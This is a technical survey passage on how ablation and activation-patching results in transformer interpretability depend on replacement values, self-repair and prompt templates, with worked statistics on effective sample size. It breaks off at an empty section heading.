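*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make in ablation experiments, one of which is the replacement value. They also choose the size of the units, from single neurons to whole layers, and whether to cut a unit, a connection between two units or an entire path through the network. The other three choices are which token positions to intervene at, whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. The paper tabulates seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

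They then varied the test that produced the best-known figure in the field. Wang and colleagues had replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, except at the token positions where their indirect object circuit includes that head. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% |
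| Use outputs from random three-name sentences instead of averages | Lower, significantly so only when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

The score was also higher for sentences that name the subject first than for those that name the indirect object first. A score above 100% means the circuit alone prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because the original circuit consists of connections at particular positions, and cutting the other connections is the test that best matches it.

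The differences between ablation methods aren't just measurement error, because they also appear in a transformer whose computation is known exactly. Tracr builds such transformers by compiling short programs into their weights. One of them outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries each token's position to an attention head, and the positions are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and the model fails, while resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, which doesn't change the output. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation.

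Earlier researchers had scored three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the searches used resample ablation, and all three seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, then scored all three against the resample-ablation circuit. All three recovered it perfectly.

They advise choosing the replacement to suit the question. Someone who wants to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict that a name comes next should use zero ablation. An average over sentences that all end in a name is better for someone who takes that prediction for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. The same reasoning applies to a single head, where the choice of token positions also matters, because ablating a head at every position also removes whatever it does earlier in the sentence.

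Sometimes no suitable average exists. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned mathematical reasoning from the outputs of a larger one. To test whether heads that entered the model's circuits during this training mattered more than heads from the base model's circuits, they mean-ablated five of each kind in a pilot on competition problems. Ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They argue that the prompts varied too much in length and content for an average output to be a good reference, so they used zero ablation for the main experiments.

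Zero ablation did separate the groups. On the same set of problems, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the new heads and to 53.0 without the base model's heads. On a harder competition, removing the new heads lowered the score from 30.0 to 26.6, while removing the base model's heads left it unchanged. Removing a third group, taken from circuits for trivia questions, brought the score on every benchmark to zero, which looks more like a broken model than the loss of one ability. Park and colleagues claim only that the heads are necessary in the sense that performance drops when they are completely off. That restraint is sensible, because the equal damage from the two groups in the pilot may have been the correct result, and separating them doesn't by itself make zero ablation a better method.

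### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A head's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logits, with everything after it held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change that follows when the later layers run on the altered stream, which is what $\Delta(h)$ measures. If $D(h)$ is the direct contribution that an ablation removes, then

$$\text{self-repair}(h) = D(h)-\Delta(h)$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

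The gap can also be negative. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers and have little direct effect on the answer, so most of their effect comes through later heads. Rushing and Nanda call a negative gap for a helpful head breakage, since later components do worse without it. Removing one head may cause both breakage and self-repair. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly and enables a later head to add another 0.4, and that backups supply 0.6 when the first head is removed. The logit falls by 0.3, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.2, a third of what the backups supplied.

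Wang and colleagues discovered this kind of compensation in 2022, when backup name movers took over from the name movers they had ablated. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers while a model recalled facts, saw later layers compensate, and named this the Hydra effect. Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, so the compensation could still have been specific to those tasks or to removing so much at once.

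Rushing and Nanda ruled that out. They resample-ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of ordinary training text, and many heads had a smaller total effect than direct effect. They repeated the measurement on six other models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 7B, testing each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model, while ablating early heads tended to cause breakage.

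The effects vary a great deal around the averages. Ablating a single head in Pythia-410M changed the logit by much more than the head's direct effect on some tokens, and in the opposite direction on others, where the model did better without the head. For one head with substantial direct effects, those effects had no clear relation to the result of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as later layers restoring 70% of what a late head contributes, describes the data. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation effect by multiplying it by a standard factor.

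### Where the compensation comes from

Part of it comes from the final normalisation. If $S$ is the factor by which the model divides the residual stream before unembedding, and $S'$ is its value after the ablation, then a head with nothing else downstream changes the logit of the correct token by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and every remaining contribution grows. With a logit of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term adds 0.30, enough to hide most of a direct effect of 0.5.

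The type of ablation also affects this ratio. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head contributed most with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, after limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100%. They treat this as a rough indication, and elsewhere describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect.

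A study of logit differences should see less of this, since a logit difference is often far smaller than a single logit.

Another part of the compensation comes from components that were already counteracting the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that addition, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the compensation. In Llama 7B, the most active one made up for at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

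Attention heads can do the same. Copy-suppression heads, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, attend to the token the model is about to predict and lower its logit. When the name movers stop promoting Mary, these heads lower Mary's logit less.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put the parts into one account for the logit difference:

$$\Delta = D - R - B - N$$

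$R$ is the release of copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. When the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL were zeroed, the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss, of which 0.32 came from copy suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs. That leaves about 0.14 for normalisation, a modest share, as expected for a logit difference.

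They then compared six Pythia models, setting the ablation in each to remove a contribution of about 0.8 logits. In a further run, they also held the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the ablation.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with both responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
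| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the logit difference was slightly higher after the ablation because other heads compensated for the loss of the heads that retrieve the name. The last column shows that the logit difference fell when those other heads were held fixed. Judged by the total effect alone, the heads that retrieve the name would have seemed useless or mildly harmful. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the drop with the other heads held fixed was twice the contribution removed, because holding heads fixed has further effects downstream.

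Gupta and colleagues conclude that larger models make up for less of the damage. One reason is that larger models have less copy suppression to release. Copy suppression takes away about 5% of the intact logit difference in the largest model, compared with 25% in the smallest. They report a similar trend in the OPT model family. But they had only one training run for each size, and their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs. The results in the table also look more like a jump between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady trend. The safer conclusion is that equal ablation effects in two models don't imply equal contributions.

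### Backups that switch on, or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablated component already respond to it in the intact model, and that ablation only changes the size of the signal they respond to. On this account, the term "backup" is misleading because it suggests a component that stays idle until another one fails.

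To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They gave four models of seven to nine billion parameters pairs of true and false statements, and identified one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the preference for the right verdict. They then set those neurons to a chosen dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the two statements, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. If a later component switched on when the signal failed, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it responded in proportion, its contribution should follow a line:

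$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those, so their support for the right verdict grew as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, typically to within 9% of the range.

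The dose also shows why zero is not a neutral replacement. In an invented example, a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 3. Zero is well below the value for "false", so zero ablation gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, which reverses the signal, and +3 on the false one, which triples it. The measured compensation therefore depends on a dose that the researcher didn't choose and that differs from prompt to prompt.

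It is less clear how far this replaces the older picture. Most of the evidence comes from a single task and concerns neurons and other small units, which Ahmad and colleagues selected because their outputs corresponded to words about truth or falsity. Five doses can rule out a sharp switch but not other smooth curves. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation, based on a difference between two sets of logits after they swapped a signal. This doesn't contradict the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, which refers to a single logit after resample ablation. On the indirect object task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues' intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights.

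The measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fit a gradual response by the backup name movers rather well, although the paper describes these heads as dormant. In the intact GPT-2 small, the eight backups already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference. After Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the backups contributed 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The response grew with the number of name movers removed. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

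Whichever description is right, ablating a name mover underestimates what it contributes in the intact model, and ablating only a backup shows little about what it can do when the name movers are missing.

### What a small or a large effect proves

Suppose the logit difference equals the larger of two heads' signals, 3 from the first head and 2 from the second. Ablating the second head changes nothing, ablating the first lowers the logit difference by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 3. The second head looks irrelevant to the task when ablated alone, although it supplies the whole logit difference once the first is gone. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same zero effect when ablated alone, so no score computed from these quantities in the intact model can distinguish them.

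A null result is therefore evidence that the model can do without the head on these prompts when everything else is intact, but the head may still contribute. Later layers may compensate for the loss of its direct effect, or it may write a nearly constant vector that mean ablation preserves. Opposite effects can also cancel in the average, and a misplaced hook may have left the head unablated. Computing the direct effect alongside the total effect reveals compensation, and using a second replacement method often reveals a nearly constant contribution.

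Rushing and Nanda aren't very worried about the consequences for circuit research. Researchers looking for a circuit mostly need to know which heads matter at all, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they should stand out even if compensation hides part of their effect. This reasoning holds where compensation is partial, as it was on average in ordinary text, but not for the smaller Pythia models on the indirect object task, where the combined effect of the most important heads vanished.

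A large effect also doesn't establish that a head has a specific role. The trivia heads of Park and colleagues had the largest possible effect on every benchmark, including mathematics, but that doesn't make them mathematics heads. A head may also matter because it passes on something that many later computations need, such as the position of a token. Or the replacement itself may cause the damage, as Li and Janson found for most of the zero-ablation effect in GPT-2 small. To establish a specific role, a researcher has to show what the head reads, what it writes and which later components use that output.

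Activation patching has the same difficulty. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the standard estimate of a component's effect includes interactions, meaning how much that effect depends on the state of the other components. In the indirect object circuit, these interactions hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others. They considered several ways of removing the interactions and found that each fails in predictable circumstances.

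### Ablating heads together

For two heads, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

$$I(a,b) = \Delta(\{a,b\})-\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)$$

The interaction is positive when the heads can stand in for each other. In the example with signals of 3 and 2, the separate effects add up to 1 and the joint effect is 3, so the interaction is 2. The interaction is negative when the heads work in sequence. Suppose one head detects the repeated name, another uses that information, and together they add 3 to the logit difference. Removing either head may then lower the difference by 3, and removing both also lowers it by 3, so the separate effects add up to 6, twice the joint effect. A sum of single-head effects, reported as a share of the logit difference, can therefore be too low or too high.

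Group ablation is most useful for detecting redundancy. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. But researchers have to choose which heads to group. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more, and two heads may show no interaction until a third is removed.

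Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by starting from a known group of heads. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the group intact and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect on the output grows. This growth includes all the interactions between the head and the group, and the computation needed rises only in proportion to the number of heads. With the three name movers as the known group, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

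They also checked whether any sufficiently damaging ablation would expose the same backups. They sampled 5,000 random groups of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by ablating them. The success rate with these groups was 40%, worse than chance. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with an independent measure of compensation in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they did better than the next most typical heads of the same kind in only five. The method also requires that the primary heads first be found by other means.

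A joint ablation also reveals less about each head in the group. If removing eleven heads destroys a behaviour, removing four of them might have been enough, or removing any eleven heads from those layers might do similar damage. Researchers can narrow this down by restoring heads one at a time. They can also hold a suspected backup head at its intact output while removing the primary heads, since any additional loss then comes from preventing the backup's response.

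Redundancy can also depend on the prompt. In a hypothetical model that has to name which of four listed fruits is missing from a second list, one layer tracks which fruits have appeared, and a cruder mechanism elsewhere favours the last fruit of the first list. If that fruit is the missing one, both mechanisms favour the right answer, and ablating the layer might lower the logit difference only from 4.0 to 3.7. If the missing fruit is then put in place of another fruit in the second list, the replaced fruit becomes the right answer and the cruder mechanism favours a wrong one. The same ablation might then lower the logit difference from 2.0 to −1.5. The layer is nearly expendable on the first prompt but essential on the second, although the weights and the task are the same, and a researcher who tested only prompts of the first kind would not discover this.

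## How much can a handful of prompts tell?

In the example of the missing fruit, one prompt made a layer look expendable and another made it look essential. An ablation effect reported for a whole task is an estimate of an average over a population of prompts:

$$\mu_h = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[e(h,x)]$$

Here $P$ is the population of prompts that the claim is about, and $e(h,x)$ is the effect on one prompt $x$ from $P$ in a single trained model. If the effects have standard deviation $\sigma$ and a researcher draws $n$ prompts independently from $P$, the average effect has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. More prompts make the estimate more precise, but if they all come from a narrower population than $P$, the average estimates the mean effect for that narrower population instead of for $P$.

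A few prompts would be enough if the model did the task the same way every time. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) states this assumption: circuits are stable structures in the weights, and the same components identify the indirect object whether the names are Mary and John or Alice and Bob. According to Wu and colleagues, much earlier circuit research relies on some version of it.

### How much effects vary from prompt to prompt

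Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for edges, which are connections from the output of one component to the input of another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. For each prompt and each edge, they replaced the signal passing along the edge with its value on a corrupted version of the prompt, reran the model and recorded the change in the model's output. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect.

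It isn't entirely clear which task this figure describes. The main text attributes the exact scores to the indirect object task, but the plot's caption attributes them to the greater-than task. The paper's list of limitations names both, so Méloux and colleagues evidently measured both, but only in GPT-2 small.

When the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean effect, an estimate of the mean from one prompt has a relative standard error of 50%. The error falls to 25% with four independent prompts, 10% with 25, and 5% with 100. If a head's average effect is 1.3 logits, one prompt could easily show 0.7 or 1.9, but an average over 100 prompts would usually be within about 0.13 of the true value.

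These are edge scores, though, and the spread for whole heads could be smaller or larger. Ablating a head removes all its outgoing edges at once. If their effects vary independently, they partly cancel and the head's relative spread is smaller. If the effects rise and fall together, it stays near one half. The relative spread grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. A head whose effects have a standard deviation of five times their mean needs 10,000 prompts for the 5% precision that the typical edge reaches with 100. Researchers should compute the spread for each head they report instead of borrowing a figure.

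### From scores to circuits

Méloux and colleagues then tested how this variation affects circuits using the bootstrap, a standard way to find out how much a result depends on the sample. They drew 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the full circuit search on each dataset and compared the resulting sets of edges by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The mean index was 0.561.

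That mean covers three models and three tasks. The individual results are more informative, especially alongside two other comparisons, in which Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
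| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on verb agreement means very little, because that circuit has only one edge. The other circuits are small too. On the indirect object task, the standard settings gave about 20 edges in GPT-2 small. At that size, two circuits that share 16 edges have a Jaccard index of 0.67. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same settings gave seven edges, and two seven-edge circuits that share four score only 0.40. The Llama circuit was also a poor model of the network. Its answers differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the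 bootstrap datasets, so its instability is weak evidence about how Llama does the task.

Selecting heads for a circuit makes their scores look less stable than they are. Suppose two heads have true effects of 0.30 and 0.28, each measured with a standard error of 0.05, and the circuit has room for only one of them. Their ranking will often flip from one sample to the next, even though both measurements are quite good. A Jaccard index of 0.56 therefore doesn't mean that the individual scores are only 56% reliable. This problem fully affects a researcher who reports "the five most important heads", but not one who reports the effect of a single head chosen in advance.

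The strongest components seem to be more stable than the full list. In another experiment on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the data, the scoring method, the intervention and the pruning all at once, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. One of those seven, the direct connection from head 9.9 to the logits, appeared in 84%. A few prompts may be enough to find a head that strong, but probably not to decide which weaker heads belong in the circuit.

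### Noise from the estimator

Some of the variation comes from the scoring method, not the model. Computing exact effects takes a separate run for every edge on every prompt, so most researchers approximate them with gradients. The simplest approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of these approximate scores was often larger than their mean. When it is, averaging over 100 prompts gives a relative standard error of at least 10%, and reaching 5% takes at least 400 prompts.

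Better estimators can remove part of this noise. The widely used EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps and averages the slopes $g_k$ along the way. Wu and colleagues propose a variant called CEAP, for conductance-based edge attribution patching. For an activation that goes from $a^0$ to $a^K$, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG:}\quad \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP:}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

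EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, while CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moved during that step. The difference matters when an activation moves quickly through a range where it has no effect. Wu and colleagues construct a function with two branches, where the first changes the output by 2/3 and the second by 1. The first branch makes 60% of its movement on a plateau where the slope is zero, but EAP-IG gives the plateau only a third of the weight, so it wrongly ranks the first branch above the second. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such branches correctly.

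To test it, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits, using two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. So some of the resampling variance that Méloux and colleagues reported is avoidable, though CEAP cannot remove real differences between prompts.

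Someone who ablates whole heads needs neither approximation. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes 14,400 short runs, which is little work for a model of that size. The effects are then exact for each prompt and replacement value, so any variation among them is a real difference rather than approximation error.

### Do different templates use different circuits?

Wu and colleagues argue that much of this real variation comes from templates. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement sentences from many templates. Each circuit was just large enough to reproduce the model's behaviour fairly well on average. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

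This seems to conflict with the result from Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.799 across paraphrases, compared with 0.561 across bootstrap samples, but the two studies measured different things. The 0.799 excludes verb agreement, because Méloux and colleagues considered those prompts too simple to paraphrase. They also averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which smooths out differences between sentences, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences. The circuits from Méloux and colleagues had at most a few dozen edges under the standard settings, while Wu and colleagues used a target of 826 in their detailed examples.

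The comparison within the Méloux study also doesn't show that wording matters less than sampling. On the five combinations of model and task that have all three measurements, the mean is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. In theory, bootstrap samples should differ from one another about as much as new datasets of the same size do. The large gap between the bootstrap and new datasets suggests that something besides the choice of prompts changed between the experiments, perhaps the size of the datasets or the circuits. The circuit errors also suggest this. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object task, the error was 0.66 with the bootstrap but 0.15 with new datasets.

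A fairer comparison uses the same procedure to measure the effects of rewording the prompts and of drawing a new sample. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for prompts that ask a model to rate text. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the circuits in Qwen2.5-7B for the original and reworded instructions shared 74.9% of their edges. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%. In this case, a mild rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample did.

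The templates in the Wu study differ in where they place the noun that decides the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", that noun is six words back, so the model has to carry its number forward to the position where it predicts the verb. In "The teachers the parent", the noun is the last word, so its number is already at that position. This difference may well be what separates the two groups. If so, the label "subject-verb agreement" covers two problems that a network could reasonably solve differently.

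Wu and colleagues used these two sentences for a more direct test. The circuit for the first sentence had 712 edges and the circuit for the second had 754. The two circuits shared about 164 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.126. In the full model, the right verb forms for the second sentence were more probable than the wrong ones by 0.120. This difference was 0.072 with the second sentence's own circuit, but −0.224 with the first sentence's circuit, which made the wrong forms more probable.

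The separation is weaker in other settings. For the greater-than task, where the "templates" differ only in the decade of the starting year, the circuits form a continuum. In small models trained on code, circuits for different templates had average Jaccard indices of roughly 0.2 to 0.45. Wu and colleagues had hoped that models trained to use few nonzero weights would merge their circuits for different templates. As the weights became sparser, overlap increased both between templates and between tasks, which suggests that the model was reusing the same few parts across tasks.

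### What low overlap means for a head

Two circuits can also share few edges and still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a series of unrelated words, then the beginning of the series again, and must supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control set that mixed the bands, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

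In the largest model, the mean Jaccard index was 0.385 for pairs of circuits from the same band and 0.366 for pairs from different bands. Only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample from its band, it kept 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy. Edges that were supposedly specific to one band also helped almost as much on the others. They attribute this to the network having many interchangeable routes, which the search picks among more or less arbitrarily.

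To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits in those models differed in function as well as structure. Telling different mechanisms from different descriptions of one mechanism therefore requires a transfer test, in which a circuit found on one kind of prompt is run on another. Although it is only one pair, the pair of sentences from Wu and colleagues is better evidence than the overlap figures because it failed such a test.

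A head may also keep its role when the circuits around it differ. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each indirect object prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters according to whether the indirect object or the subject came first in the opening pair of names. The 15 wordings made no clear difference. Head 9.9 was a name mover in both clusters but received very different signals. When the indirect object came second, other heads marked it as the second item of a pair. When it came first, the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive at best. Most of the difference lay upstream of the head. Comparing edges would reveal it, but ablating 9.9 might have a similar effect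 on both kinds of sentence.

In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the circuits clustered by wording. So a set of prompts that balances name order but uses only one sentence frame might be adequate for GPT-2 small and misleading for Pythia-160M. Researchers can find out which features of a prompt need to vary only by testing prompts that differ in those features.

The most direct evidence on ablation effects comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026). They searched for a verb-agreement circuit in the final version of Pythia-1B using 400 pairs of sentences like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Head 13.7 carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the end of the sentence. On 192 other pairs built the same way, mean ablation of this head lowered the average logit difference from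 3.48 to 1.15, a loss of 67%. They then ablated a small circuit, made up of this head and 18 neurons, on other kinds of sentence.

| Sentences | Intact logit difference | Share lost when the circuit is ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, as in the search | 3.48 | 78% |
| Relative clause about the subject | 4.48 | 86% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | 4.30 | 76% |
| Nothing between noun and verb | 6.49 | 67% |
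| Sentences from Wikipedia | 4.29 | 73% |

Prompts built on one pattern predicted the result on the others quite well. The effect was weakest when the verb directly followed the noun, where the model has the least need to carry the noun's number forward. Yao and colleagues also report that the circuit stopped working when they added an adverb to the end of the prompt. Testing only relative clauses, however many, would not have revealed this failure.

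These results don't contradict those of Wu and colleagues, since a circuit can remain important on a new template even if a new search on that template would find mostly different edges. They are mildly encouraging for someone studying a single head, but they come from one model and one grammatical rule. For the new sentence types, Yao and colleagues report the effect of the whole circuit, not of head 13.7 alone.

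### Three hundred prompts that count as ten

If effects differ between templates, prompts from the same template are not independent, and $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is too small. Suppose that the effect on prompt $j$ of template $t$ is

$$e_{tj} = \mu + a_t + b_{tj}$$

where $a_t$ is shared by all prompts of the template and $b_{tj}$ belongs to one prompt. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance that lies between templates, which is also the correlation between two prompts of the same template. With $T$ templates of $m$ prompts each, the average has variance

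$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{T}+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{Tm}=\frac{\sigma^2}{Tm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective number of prompts, or how many independent prompts would give the same amount of information.

With three templates of 100 prompts each and a correlation of 0.3 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is $1+99\times0.3=30.7$, so the 300 prompts give about as much information as 10 independent ones. If the standard deviation is half the mean, as it was for edges, the relative standard error is 16%, whereas a researcher who treats all 300 prompts as independent would report 3%.

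| Templates × prompts | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective prompts | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 30 | 3.7 | 8 | 18% |
| 3 × 100 | 300 | 30.7 | 10 | 16% |
| 3 × 1,000 | 3,000 | 300.7 | 10 | 16% |
| 30 × 10 | 300 | 3.7 | 81 | 6% |
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 3% |

With three templates, going from 30 prompts to 3,000 barely raises the effective number of prompts. That number can't exceed $T/\rho$, which is 10 here. At this correlation, even the 15 templates of Wang and colleagues would be equivalent to at most 50 independent prompts. Writing another template is nearly always better than putting more names into an old one.

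The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. It varies between heads, so researchers should estimate it from their own data by comparing the variance between templates with the variance within them. At a correlation of 0.05, the same 300 prompts would provide as much information as about 50 independent ones. Three templates are too few to estimate the correlation well, and they also make the confidence interval wider. A 95% interval computed from three template averages extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual two. If the standard error is 16% of the effect, the interval extends 69% of the effect in each direction.

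Anything several prompts share can act like a template. GPT-2 small failed nearly all of the 45 sentences about "the keys" from Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, but those sentences were closer to one observation than to 45.

### The fixed set of sentences

Psychologists have faced this problem too. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised how they analysed experiments on language. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. The usual test took into account that another 50 people might respond differently, but it treated the 40 words as if they were the only words of interest. A significant result therefore supported the claim that other people would read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs, but not the claim the experimenter wanted to make about nouns and verbs in general.

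An ablation study tests one model, which gives the same output every time it runs on the same prompt, so all the uncertainty about the task comes from the choice of sentences. A researcher who computes a standard error from 300 prompts as if they were independent, when the prompts come from only three templates, commits Clark's fallacy at the level of templates, because the calculation treats the names as a sample but the templates as the whole task. The standard error is correct for a claim about those three templates but misleading for a claim about indirect object identification.

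Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be phrased in endless ways. The real obstacle is that no list of all the ways to express an indirect object exists from which to draw a random sample. With a good random sample, researchers could describe a population of any size. Instead, they make up templates that are short, grammatical and easy to vary, and the average effect depends on the mixture they choose. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 1.2 with one order of names and 0.4 with the other, the correct average is 0.8 for a population split evenly between the two orders and 1.12 for one in which nine prompts in ten use the first.

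Ordinary text offers a population of prompts that the researcher didn't invent. Yao and colleagues partly achieved this with their Wikipedia test, but they used only 80 examples and had to write the contrasting version of each sentence themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. That would make the population uniform, but the claim that a circuit generalises across its task would then be true by definition. It is probably more useful to state the population narrowly, report the average for each template, and test the result on templates left out of the search for important heads.

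### When one probe is enough

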